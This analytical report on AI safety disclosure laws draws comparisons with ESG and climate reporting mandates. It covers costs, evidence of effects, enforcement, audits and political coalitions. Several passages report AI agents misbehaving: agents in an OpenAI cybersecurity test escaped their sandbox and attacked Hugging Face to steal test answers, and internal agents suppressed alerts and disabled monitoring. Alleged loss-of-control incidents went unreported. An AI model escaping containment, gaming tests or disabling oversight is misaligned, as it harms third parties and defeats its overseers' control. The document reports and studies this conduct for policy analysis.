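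| Downar and colleagues | Emissions down about 8% | Site reports, checked by outside verifiers | Unclear |
| Tomar | Emissions down 7.9% | Site reports, with electronic checks by the EPA | Competitors' figures; fear of new laws |
| Christensen and colleagues | Citations down 11%, injuries down 13% | The mine safety regulator | Investors |
| Bonetti and colleagues | Salts in rivers down 9% to 14% | Water monitoring stations | Local media, campaigners and protesters |
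| Chen and colleagues | Less pollution, lower profits | City pollution figures; company accounts | Government and other stakeholders |
| Fiechter and colleagues | More CSR activity | Measures of company activity | Unclear |

The true effects may be smaller than these estimates, since journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. But the estimates come from different countries and industries, and several rest on data that companies could not easily manipulate. Disclosure probably changes conduct modestly when it covers something specific and measurable.

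### What reporting costs

Companies pay to produce a report, and they may also pay to change their practices because of it. Official estimates mostly cover the cost of producing the report.

When the European Commission proposed the CSRD in 2021, it expected companies to spend €1.2 billion on setting up their reporting and €3.6 billion a year after that. That averages about €24,000 up front and €73,000 a year for each of the roughly 49,000 companies it planned to cover. In February 2025 the Commission estimated that its first two omnibus packages would save about €6.3 billion a year in administrative costs. That estimate includes savings from changes to other laws, such as the EU's carbon border levy, so the saving from reduced sustainability reporting alone is smaller. The estimate also leaves out any harm that the lost reports and due diligence would have prevented.

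The SEC expected its 2024 climate rule to cost a company between about $197,000 and $739,000 a year, averaged over the first ten years. The amount depended on what the company had to disclose and what it was already doing. Such forecasts can be far too low, as the SEC's $90,000 estimate for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was.

The cost of changing conduct varies more. Christensen and colleagues estimate that working more safely raised coal mines' labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. Tomar found that companies with American sites increased capital spending by 2.5% of assets, but the increase did not last and profit margins did not change significantly.

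Downar and colleagues also found no significant change in gross margins, but their test could easily have missed a real cost. The average British company in their sample emitted about 808,000 tonnes a year, so an 8% cut is about 65,000 tonnes. At €100 a tonne, a price they consider extremely high, this cut would cost €6.5 million. That is about 0.02% of these companies' average sales of almost $40 billion, too little to detect in a comparison of gross margins.

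Reporting costs much less per tonne of emissions avoided at large emitters. If the average British company's report cost $739,000, the SEC's upper figure, reporting would cost about $11 per tonne avoided. On the same assumptions, it would cost almost $200 per tonne at the median company, which emitted only about 47,000 tonnes. This supports the EU's argument for concentrating on the largest companies, although the EU selects them by staff and turnover, not by emissions.

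Supporters of reporting also dispute that it makes companies less competitive. ECGI's *The Real Effect of Harmonizing Climate Disclosures*, a post by one of the researchers behind a study of standardised climate reports, says these reports helped companies streamline their operations and attract foreign capital.

### The cost for a manufacturer and an AI developer

The brake parts maker that dropped out of the CSRD had €200 million in turnover. Reporting would have cost it 0.04% of its turnover at the average of €73,000 a year. A manufacturer with $200 million in revenue would have paid 0.1% of its revenue at the low end of the SEC's range and 0.37% at the high end. It would probably have been nearer the low end, because the SEC exempted smaller companies from reporting emissions.

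There seems to be no official estimate of what SB 53 or the EU's AI code costs a developer, so any calculation has to start from assumptions. Suppose a developer already tests its models and needs five more people, at $400,000 each, to write frameworks and reports and deal with regulators. That comes to $2 million a year. A developer that did no serious testing before the law might need 40 specialists at $500,000 each and $5 million for outside evaluators, or $25 million in total.

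| Company | Yearly revenue | Yearly cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, EU average | €200 million | €73,000 | 0.04% |
| Manufacturer, SEC low estimate | $200 million | $197,000 | 0.10% |
| Manufacturer, SEC high estimate | $200 million | $739,000 | 0.37% |
| Developer, paperwork only | $2 billion | $2 million | 0.10% |
| Developer, paperwork only | $20 billion | $2 million | 0.01% |
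| Developer, testing from scratch | $2 billion | $25 million | 1.25% |
| Developer, testing from scratch | $20 billion | $25 million | 0.13% |

Under these assumptions, a developer with $2 billion in revenue bears about the same relative burden as a manufacturer if it only has to add paperwork, and a heavier one if it has to start testing. AI reporting is therefore cheap in total, but not necessarily for each company. Even if 12 developers each spent $25 million a year, the total would be $300 million, less than a tenth of what the Commission expected the CSRD to cost.

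Delaying a release could cost a developer more than compliance staff do. If a new model would earn $5 billion a year, each week the release waits for the transparency report delays about $96 million in revenue. A developer can avoid most of this delay by writing the report during testing, but a duty to answer a regulator's questions before release would be harder to plan for.

### Whether disclosure displaces stronger rules

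A reporting law could reduce emissions by 8% and still do harm if legislators would otherwise have passed something more effective. EDHEC Climate Institute's *From the Tragedy of the Horizon to the Tragicomedy of Climate Disclosure* argues that roughly this happened with climate policy. In 2015 Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, proposed better disclosure of climate risks to start a cycle in which investors priced the risks, governments acted more boldly and companies innovated. He never said that disclosure would be enough. But governments wrote reporting rules while carbon prices stayed too low and fossil fuel subsidies continued, because the rules let them look active without raising anyone's energy bill.

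In this account, the substitution also helped cause the rollback. Reporting expanded without the climate policies it was supposed to support, so opponents could call it both intrusive and useless. Few companies had yet gained from the transition, which left the fossil fuel industry with more political power than the rules' defenders. The institute still wants to keep sustainability reporting, but to combine it with regulation, taxes and public investment.

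The reply is that stronger rules were often not available. In SMU's *Emissions Disclosures by U.S. Manufacturers Shows Reductions* (2020), Tomar notes that plans for a national carbon market in the US failed after 2009, and says that disclosure seems to meet less resistance. IESE, the business school where Bonetti works, similarly says that banning fracking may be politically impossible. Disclosure can also help people campaign for stricter rules later, as it helped the anti-fracking groups.

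Both sides have a point, and nobody can observe what governments would have done without disclosure. But Tomar's finding about senators strengthens the substitution argument. If companies cut emissions partly because they feared a stricter law, a reporting rule that makes such a law less likely also weakens one reason reporting works.

The order of events in California suggests that AI disclosure rules did not displace stronger regulation, because SB 53 came only after the veto of the more demanding SB 1047. Illinois then added compulsory audits to the same basic design, which suggests that a disclosure law can lead to stronger duties. Disclosure could still displace stronger regulation later, if legislators treat safety frameworks as a reason not to regulate the models themselves.

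### Why the results transfer poorly to AI

Researchers studying carbon disclosure can compare companies' emissions in tonnes. Downar and colleagues call greenhouse gases a relative exception in ESG because most social and environmental topics have no generally accepted measure. AI risk has no agreed unit either, and nobody knows how to add the risk of a cyberattack to the risk of losing control of a model.

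There are also too few developers to measure the law's effect well, and there is no good comparison group. SB 53 took effect on the same day for all large developers doing business in California. Developers just below the revenue threshold are smaller and may build weaker models, and those that stay out of California and Europe probably differ in other ways too. The large developers had begun to publish safety policies before any law required it, so some of the effect may have come early, as it did with the EU's 2014 directive.

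The effect of reporting laws is even harder to measure when the disasters they are meant to prevent are rare. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and reporting laws halve it. The benefit would be enormous, but the chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would rise only from about 90% to 95%. With or without the laws, the most likely record would be ten years with no catastrophe.

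Christensen and colleagues faced a similar problem, since only five mining accidents between 2000 and 2014 counted as disasters. They could study injuries instead, because injuries were common and the regulator had years of records. AI incident reports are a poor substitute for now, because there is no official count from before the laws and a rise after them could simply mean that developers notice more incidents.

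Even with a good count, researchers would need a long time to detect an effect as small as the ones in the carbon studies. If developers had 60 reportable incidents a year, the total would often vary by eight or so through chance alone, and an 8% improvement would mean only about five fewer incidents. To have an even chance of distinguishing that improvement from luck, researchers would need about 1,200 incidents from before the change and a similar number from after it, or about 20 years of records on each side.

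### What researchers could measure instead

The fracking study suggests looking for evidence from sources other than the companies. Outside testers could put the same set of dangerous requests to every major model on its release day and record how many it answers usefully. They could also run the test on older models that are still available, to get figures from before the laws. Developers might train their models to pass the test, so the testers would have to keep some of the requests secret and replace them regularly.

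A study could also compare risks instead of companies. SB 53 covers help with biological weapons but not, for example, bad medical advice to one patient. If models had been getting safer at the same pace on both risks, and after January 2026 improved faster on weapons, the law could be part of the reason. But the Chinese poverty reports show how this comparison could mislead. If developers had moved safety staff from medical advice to weapons risks, the gap would widen even if models were no safer overall.

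Researchers could track changes in conduct that are easier to count than risk, such as how many days a developer tests a model before release, how much access outside evaluators get, and how long the developer takes to fix a reported weakness. From 2028, Illinois's auditors will also check whether developers did what their frameworks promised. Like a drop in mine citations, an increase in testing doesn't guarantee greater safety, so these counts would need to be read alongside the outside tests.

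States could check whether publication matters as much for AI as it seems to for emissions. If developers consistently test models more thoroughly before a public release than before using them only in-house, publicity may be the reason, but they may also test more because a released model reaches far more people. Only officials can see the summaries of in-house risks, so California would have to make this comparison itself or give researchers access to the summaries.

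## What companies report and who checks it

Unlike the studies of mine injuries and river pollution, studies of companies' reports have to start from what the companies chose to write. These studies can measure how much companies disclose and how the contents change when a mandate weakens, but on their own they can't establish whether a report is true or what it leaves out.

### ESG reports without a federal mandate

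American companies started publishing social and environmental reports in the mid-1970s, partly to head off regulation. By 2024, according to Fisch and Miazad, 94% of the companies in the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, issued such a report, although no federal rule required one. Outside checking was less common, with 48% of these companies obtaining assurance on their ESG reporting in 2023.

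Fisch and Miazad cite a 2024 study by Roszkowska-Menkes, Aluchna and Kamiński, which found that companies had not fully disclosed 69% of negative sustainability events in their reports. The companies may have partly disclosed some of these events, so the figure doesn't mean they concealed all of them. Calculating it required a separate list of negative events, because the reports alone don't show what was left out.

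Ratings haven't solved the problem, because the more than 600 organisations that rate companies on ESG use widely varying methods. In 2018 data, MSCI and Sustainalytics scores were consistent for only about half of the companies covered. One rater might reward a truck maker for efficient engines while another marks it down for the total emissions of its trucks. When ratings conflict like this, investors may still have to read the company's report.

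### How ESG reports changed in 2025 and 2026

Viney, McCarthy and Chapman, in *ESG Shifting Tides*, counted how often large US companies used the word "sustainability" in proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before the annual meeting. The count rose every year from 2010 to 2024, then fell in 2025 by 289 mentions across the S&P 500. That is less than one mention per company, and the total was still higher than in 2023. Fifty companies that filed early in 2026 cut their use of the word much more, to below their 2022 level.

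The same word kept becoming more common in the risk section of annual reports. A company that leaves a known risk out of that section could face a lawsuit if investors lose money, but it has more freedom to drop a topic that has become unpopular from its proxy statement. So companies retreated in their proxy statements, where omission was legally safer.

Word counts can miss both cuts to a company's reporting and information moved to another place, as the retailer Target's proxy statements show. Target used the term ESG 62 times in 2023 and not at all in 2025. Its mentions of sustainability fell only from 70 to 65, but most of the remaining mentions were in the name of a board committee. The section on sustainability had shrunk to three sentences, with a link to more information on the company's website.

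Viney and colleagues mainly blame state laws against ESG investing and the SEC's retreat from its climate rule. Investors had started to leave ESG funds earlier, in mid-2022, when rising interest rates hurt the growth stocks that many of these funds held. The funds lost another $935 million in January 2026, their fourteenth straight month of outflows. That is only about 0.15% of their assets, but companies have less reason to write for ESG investors as the group shrinks.

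### Transparency scores for AI developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the closest thing to an ESG rating for AI developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to the effects of a model after release. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled the information for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

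The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

The fall since 2024 is partly due to changes in method. The 2025 edition was the first to change the original criteria, according to Stanford HAI, and it also added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But some companies also became less open. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and withheld all three in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, OpenAI's by 14 points and Anthropic's by five.

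These scores are a useful baseline because they cover models such as Claude 4 and Grok 3, which came out before SB 53 took effect. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than the others. This is weak evidence that the code works, since the code was only months old and companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

A high score doesn't mean that a model is safe, because a developer can earn the same point for describing poor testing as for describing good testing. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish test results but often explain too little for outsiders to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has already seen the answers may look more dangerous than it is on a biology exam, and safer than it is on a test of whether it refuses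 harmful requests.

### What safety frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

Those numbers exaggerate the shortfall, because nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. It is fairer to compare developers with what their peers have already promised. A company that matched the best commitment among the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, meaning who decides and who can object. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on the role of internal auditors.

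Many of the promises were too vague for anyone to check. Developers wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or would act "as appropriate". Every framework scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Several developers judged risk relative to their competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry. If one developer drops a safeguard because a rival released a similar model without it, the rival can later cite that decision to justify dropping another.

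The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes similar variation without scoring it. Frameworks differ in how they define dangerous capabilities, how often developers test for them and how large a safety margin they leave. Some list only a pause in development as an emergency measure, while others include deleting the model's weights.

Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that weakened a commitment without a clear reason. SB 53 now requires large developers to justify such changes but doesn't prevent them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, regularly assesses nine leading AI companies. In the summer of 2026, KQED reported the institute's warning that many of them were quietly retreating from safety commitments.

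### The first accusations of broken promises

The vague wording mattered as soon as someone accused a developer of breaking SB 53. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had made this accusation against OpenAI over its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said the model had reached that risk level and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without the safeguards.

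OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy. It conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report released with the model. Fortune reported that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

A court doesn't have to accept a developer's reading of its own framework. But if the developer can publish a favourable interpretation on release day, the state has to prove that the earlier text meant something else. The state could avoid this by asking developers to explain unclear passages when they publish the framework, before anyone knows which reading will suit the developer.

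xAI faced a similar accusation before the law took effect. The watchdog AI Lab Watch found that xAI had released its model Grok Code Fast 1 in breach of a safety policy it had only just published, according to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. In both cases outsiders found the alleged breach by comparing a company's promise with its other documents. Published reports make that kind of checking possible, but it works only when the evidence of a breach is also on paper.

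There seems to be no public assessment of how well developers have followed the EU's code. One would be hard to write, because the full frameworks and model reports go to the AI Office.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-known AI incident of SB 53's first year did not lead to a report under the law. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They were trying to steal the answers to their test, and they accessed five customer datasets, among other things. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

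OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and published a longer account in August. A state emergency official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local).

The Institute for Law & AI considers the answer "far from clear" under all three states' laws. Most of SB 53's categories don't apply, because nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. OpenAI's agents did get around controls, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. But it is debatable whether they deceived OpenAI, and whether this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

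Regulators would still want to study an incident like this one because it was a warning, even though it caused little lasting damage. Aviation authorities, for example, investigate near misses as well as crashes.

### Enforcement so far

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. His office is also monitoring whether the wider industry complies with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states also demanded more openness from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

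On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI. The complaint alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

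According to news accounts, the suit brings claims under public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law, which broadly bans unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. The accounts mention no claim for the penalties in SB 53. As of early December 2026, there were no known fines or lawsuits under SB 53 itself, and no known fines under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to impose fines under those rules only since August.

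The Unfair Competition Law's penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, much lower than SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a single violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both OpenAI entities Bonta sued, the total would be $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people misled, which could produce a very large total for a company with OpenAI's audience. Bonta is also asking for any profits from the alleged violations and for a court order to change how OpenAI works, which could matter more than the penalty.

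### The enforcement gap

Shen and colleagues use the term "enforcement gap" for the difference between what a law requires companies to disclose and what officials do to ensure that the disclosures appear and are accurate. Their main example is the nutrition label, which advocates often cite as a model for AI. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later abandoned random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

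They expect the same trouble with AB 2013, California's training data law, which names no agency to enforce it. The Attorney General would probably have to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law. A private plaintiff would have to show a financial loss caused by the missing disclosure, which is harder than showing that a developer used someone's work. Honest disclosure could also give copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit, so a developer might prefer to risk a small penalty for saying too little.

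Shen and colleagues recommend that a disclosure law name one responsible agency, give it enough resources and set penalties in proportion to the violation. SB 53 does better than AB 2013 on the agency and the penalties, because the Attorney General enforces it and the maximum penalty for a single violation is 400 times as high. But the state still has to find violations without being able to inspect the models.

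A safety report should at least be easier to check than a summary of training data. Outsiders can't establish what a model was trained on by asking it questions, because it may have learned from a book without reproducing it. But they can repeat many capability tests on a released model if the developer explains how it ran them. They can't do this for a model the developer uses only in-house, because they have access to neither the model nor the report.

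The state's own reports may reveal little. The Office of Emergency Services will start publishing yearly incident reports in 2027, but it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the text of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack. With so few developers, even an anonymous description of an unusual incident could reveal whose model was involved, so officials will have to choose between useful detail and confidentiality.

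### Audits and evaluators inside the companies

The EU requires companies to obtain limited assurance on their sustainability reports and has dropped its plan to require a stricter check. California considered going further for AI in an earlier version of SB 53, which, according to the California Assembly, would have required annual outside audits from 2030. The final law does not require them.

In September 2026 California adopted two further laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, which together create a state-recognised system of AI auditing that includes independent verification organisations. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office described them as the nation's first standards for outside AI audits. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state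 with a verification law of this kind, after Connecticut and Virginia. SB 813's verification scheme is voluntary. Compulsory yearly audits of frontier developers will start in Illinois, in 2028.

Developers have begun to let outsiders work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

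| Check | Required by law? | What the checker examines | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited assurance in the EU | Yes | Whether the sustainability report shows signs of material error | The assurer's opinion |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Yes | Whether the developer met its framework and transparency duties | A summary and a redacted report |
| METR at Anthropic | No | Risks and safeguards, with access similar to an employee's | METR's reports, which Anthropic can't veto but can redact narrowly |
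| Four assessors at OpenAI | No | Subjects within an agreed scope | The assessors' reports, which OpenAI can redact for confidentiality and ask to delay |

METR showed what such access can add in its October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training for good behaviour. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

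METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have formed too favourable a view of that monitoring.

METR judged whether Anthropic's conclusion was justified, but such reviews have no common standard, and another evaluator with the same access might have disagreed. Deloitte's limited assurance for Volvo Group, by contrast, did not cover whether the company's emissions were acceptable. The Illinois audit will be closer to Deloitte's work, since it tests whether a developer kept its own promises.

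No AI law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to continue these arrangements. Six companies have since promised the White House they will hire outside auditors, but that commitment is also voluntary. An evaluator that wants to keep its access has some reason to be tactful, though METR's review was critical.

Few people can do this work, and they move between the companies, the evaluators and the state. METR is already working inside both companies. Among the contributors to the SB 53 guide by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, one writer has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser now works at OpenAI. This movement spreads expertise, but a regulator may find it hard to hire auditors who have never worked for the companies they audit and are unlikely to do so later. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its supply of evaluators,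 which would also help with this problem.

### Employees who report problems

An employee can reveal an incident that the company left out of every document. SB 53 protects some employees who do this, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted.

The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Suppose a network engineer notices that a model under test has been contacting another company's servers. The engineer may be the first to see the problem but may not qualify, because their job is to keep the network running. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law to the authorities, but the engineer would need reasonable grounds to believe that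 someone had broken the law. That can be hard to judge. Lawyers still disagree, for example, about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack.

Wider protection would be an improvement that adds little burden, because developers would not have to file new reports. A company that knows any employee may speak up also has a stronger reason to report an incident itself. Some complaints would be mistaken, because people outside the safety team may misread a test that was going as planned, so the state would need staff who can recognize those mistakes.

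### Would companies keep reporting without a mandate?

ESG reporting suggests that voluntary reporting can continue after a mandate is dropped. Nearly all large American companies were publishing ESG reports before the SEC adopted its climate rule, and there is little sign that they stopped when the SEC abandoned it. This doesn't settle whether they would report without any mandate, because many of them still have to report under EU or Californian law, and once a company has collected its emissions data for one government, publishing it elsewhere takes little extra work.

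Voluntary AI reporting looks more fragile. Transparency scores fell between 2024 and 2025 even though no AI law was repealed, and some developers stopped publishing facts they had published a year before. Wan and colleagues also found that companies selling mainly to businesses were much more open than those selling to consumers, which suggests that business customers ask for information. But a bank choosing a model will ask where its data goes and has less reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent, so customer demand is unlikely to replace SB 53 on the risks the law was written for.

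Developers would also remain liable for deceptive claims if SB 53 disappeared. California did not need SB 53 to sue OpenAI over its statements about safety, and it could use the same general law against deceptive claims in a voluntary framework. That liability discourages lying, but it may also lead developers to disclose less. Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a competitor's lawyer could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer. A mandate limits that option because every covered developer has to answer the same questions.

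If the mandates ended, the largest developers would probably keep publishing frameworks and system cards, which also serve as advertising. They would have less reason to publish tests that went badly or a clear account of an incident nobody else had noticed. The number of documents might hardly change, so a study that only counted them could miss any loss of information.

### Estimating what the reports leave out

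Readers of a system card that lists good results on 12 safety tests can't tell whether the developer ran only those 12 or ran 15 and left out three. A state could reduce this problem by having developers register their tests before running them, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

A company's incident reports are easier to check against a second list of incidents. California's case against OpenAI alleges that the company had published 27 incidents but knew of more than 80, a gap that came to light because investigators could demand answers. If the numbers are right, OpenAI had published about a third of the incidents it knew about. In the ESG research, companies fully disclosed a similar share of negative events, 31%, but the similarity is probably a coincidence. The two figures count different things, and one covers a single company while the other covers a sample of many.

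Where no one has a complete list, researchers could borrow a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose a developer publishes 30 incidents, while customers and outside researchers independently record 20, and ten appear on both lists. The developer's list contains half of the incidents that outsiders found. If it also contains half of all incidents, the true total is about 60:

total ≈ (30 × 20) / 10 = 60

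The estimate is right only if the two lists are independent, and they probably aren't. An attack on another company is easy for outsiders to notice and hard for the developer to hide, so it will tend to appear on both lists, while an incident in which a model quietly misbehaves inside the developer's own network may appear on neither. This would inflate the overlap and make the estimate too low, especially for incidents involving models used only inside the company.

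## Who supports and who opposes AI reporting laws

The California Chamber of Commerce, one of the groups suing over the state's climate disclosure laws, also opposed SB 53 in 2025, as did the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and Anthropic endorsed it days before the final vote. SB 53's opponents resemble those of the ESG mandates, but its support is different. Apple backed California's climate legislation but emits little from its own operations, whereas Anthropic is one of the few companies SB 53 was written for.

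### The two coalitions

| | Climate and sustainability reporting | Frontier AI reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Companies most affected | Oil companies mostly against | Anthropic for, Meta mostly against, OpenAI for national rules |
| Investors | Strong support until about 2022, weaker since | Little organised interest |
| Campaigners | Environmental and human rights groups | AI safety, child safety and consumer groups |
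| Trump administration | Against | Prefers voluntary commitments |
| Democrats | Mostly for | Mostly for, but many refuse to give up state laws |
| Republicans | Mostly against | Split |

These ratings are rough judgements. The climate coalition included investors, who wanted the reports for their own work. The AI coalition has few members who would use the reports that way and relies more on a handful of companies, so it could lose much of its support if one or two of them changed position.

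Opponents of state AI laws have more money than supporters, most clearly in super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums for election campaigns. Leading the Future, which wants national rules instead of state ones, raised about $125 million in 2025, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. According to federal records, Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. These totals cover all subjects, so the records don't show how much went on safety reporting.

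Polls favour the supporters. Gallup found in spring 2025 that 80% of Americans, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. But Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue in the midterm campaign, so a politician who weakened a reporting law might not lose many votes.

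Lopsided votes in legislatures are not a reliable sign that support will last. The New York State Senate passed the RAISE Act by 58 votes to 1 in June 2025. The European Parliament passed the CSRD by 525 votes to 60 in November 2022, with the support of the European People's Party. Three years later, the same party led the effort to exempt nine in ten of the companies the CSRD covered.

### What legislators gave up before passage

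Legislators first weakened the AI laws while they were still bills. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied against them. Legislators also dropped mandatory outside audits and narrowed incident reporting and whistleblower protections. The vetoed SB 1047 would have gone much further, requiring developers to be able to shut a model down and barring them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

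New York's law changed after both chambers had passed it, one of them by 58 to 1. The text they approved in June 2025 also barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a law closer to California's, and legislators agreed to amend the act in return for her signature. The amended version, which replaced the original within a year, has no ban on release, and its fines are a tenth as large.

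Bargaining before passage is normal and differs from a rollback, which cuts back a law already enacted. It may have protected the laws by giving opponents less reason to attack what remains. But the SEC also narrowed its climate rule before adopting it, and opponents still sued within days.

### Colorado and Europe cut their broader AI laws

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered developers and users of AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It would have required both groups to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users to assess their systems' effects. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it. In August 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department sided with the company. In May, Colorado replaced the act with a narrower one that starts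 in January 2027. The new act drops the duty of care and the impact assessments but still requires companies to tell people when AI has influenced an important decision about them.

The EU followed a similar course with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. The final law postpones the AI Act's duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it postpones them from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were not ready.

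The Digital Omnibus left the duties of general-purpose model providers in place, so they still have to document their models, assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026, as scheduled. The omnibus also gave the AI Office more authority over AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model.

Lawmakers in both Colorado and the EU cut duties that covered many ordinary businesses, but the EU kept its separate duties for a much smaller group of model developers. This is the best evidence so far that covering few companies helps an AI law survive. Timing could also explain the difference, since neither Colorado's act nor the EU's high-risk duties had taken effect, while the EU's model duties had applied since August 2025. But in July 2025, a month before the model duties began, more than 40 European companies,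 including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to delay them by two years. The Commission refused, so the model duties survived opposition at the stage when ESG mandates were most vulnerable.

### Attempts to override state law

Congress has tried several times since 2025 to pre-empt state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that section by 99 votes to 1. The vote showed strong opposition to pre-emption, but it is little evidence of support for frontier safety reports. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who helped to remove the section, was concerned about children online and Tennessee's protection for musicians' voices.

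After another attempt failed that autumn, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatening some states' broadband funding. An executive order can't displace state law by itself, so the White House still needed Congress to act. The White House's 2026 National Policy Framework would pre-empt state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

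The later proposals to preempt state laws offer federal duties in return. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

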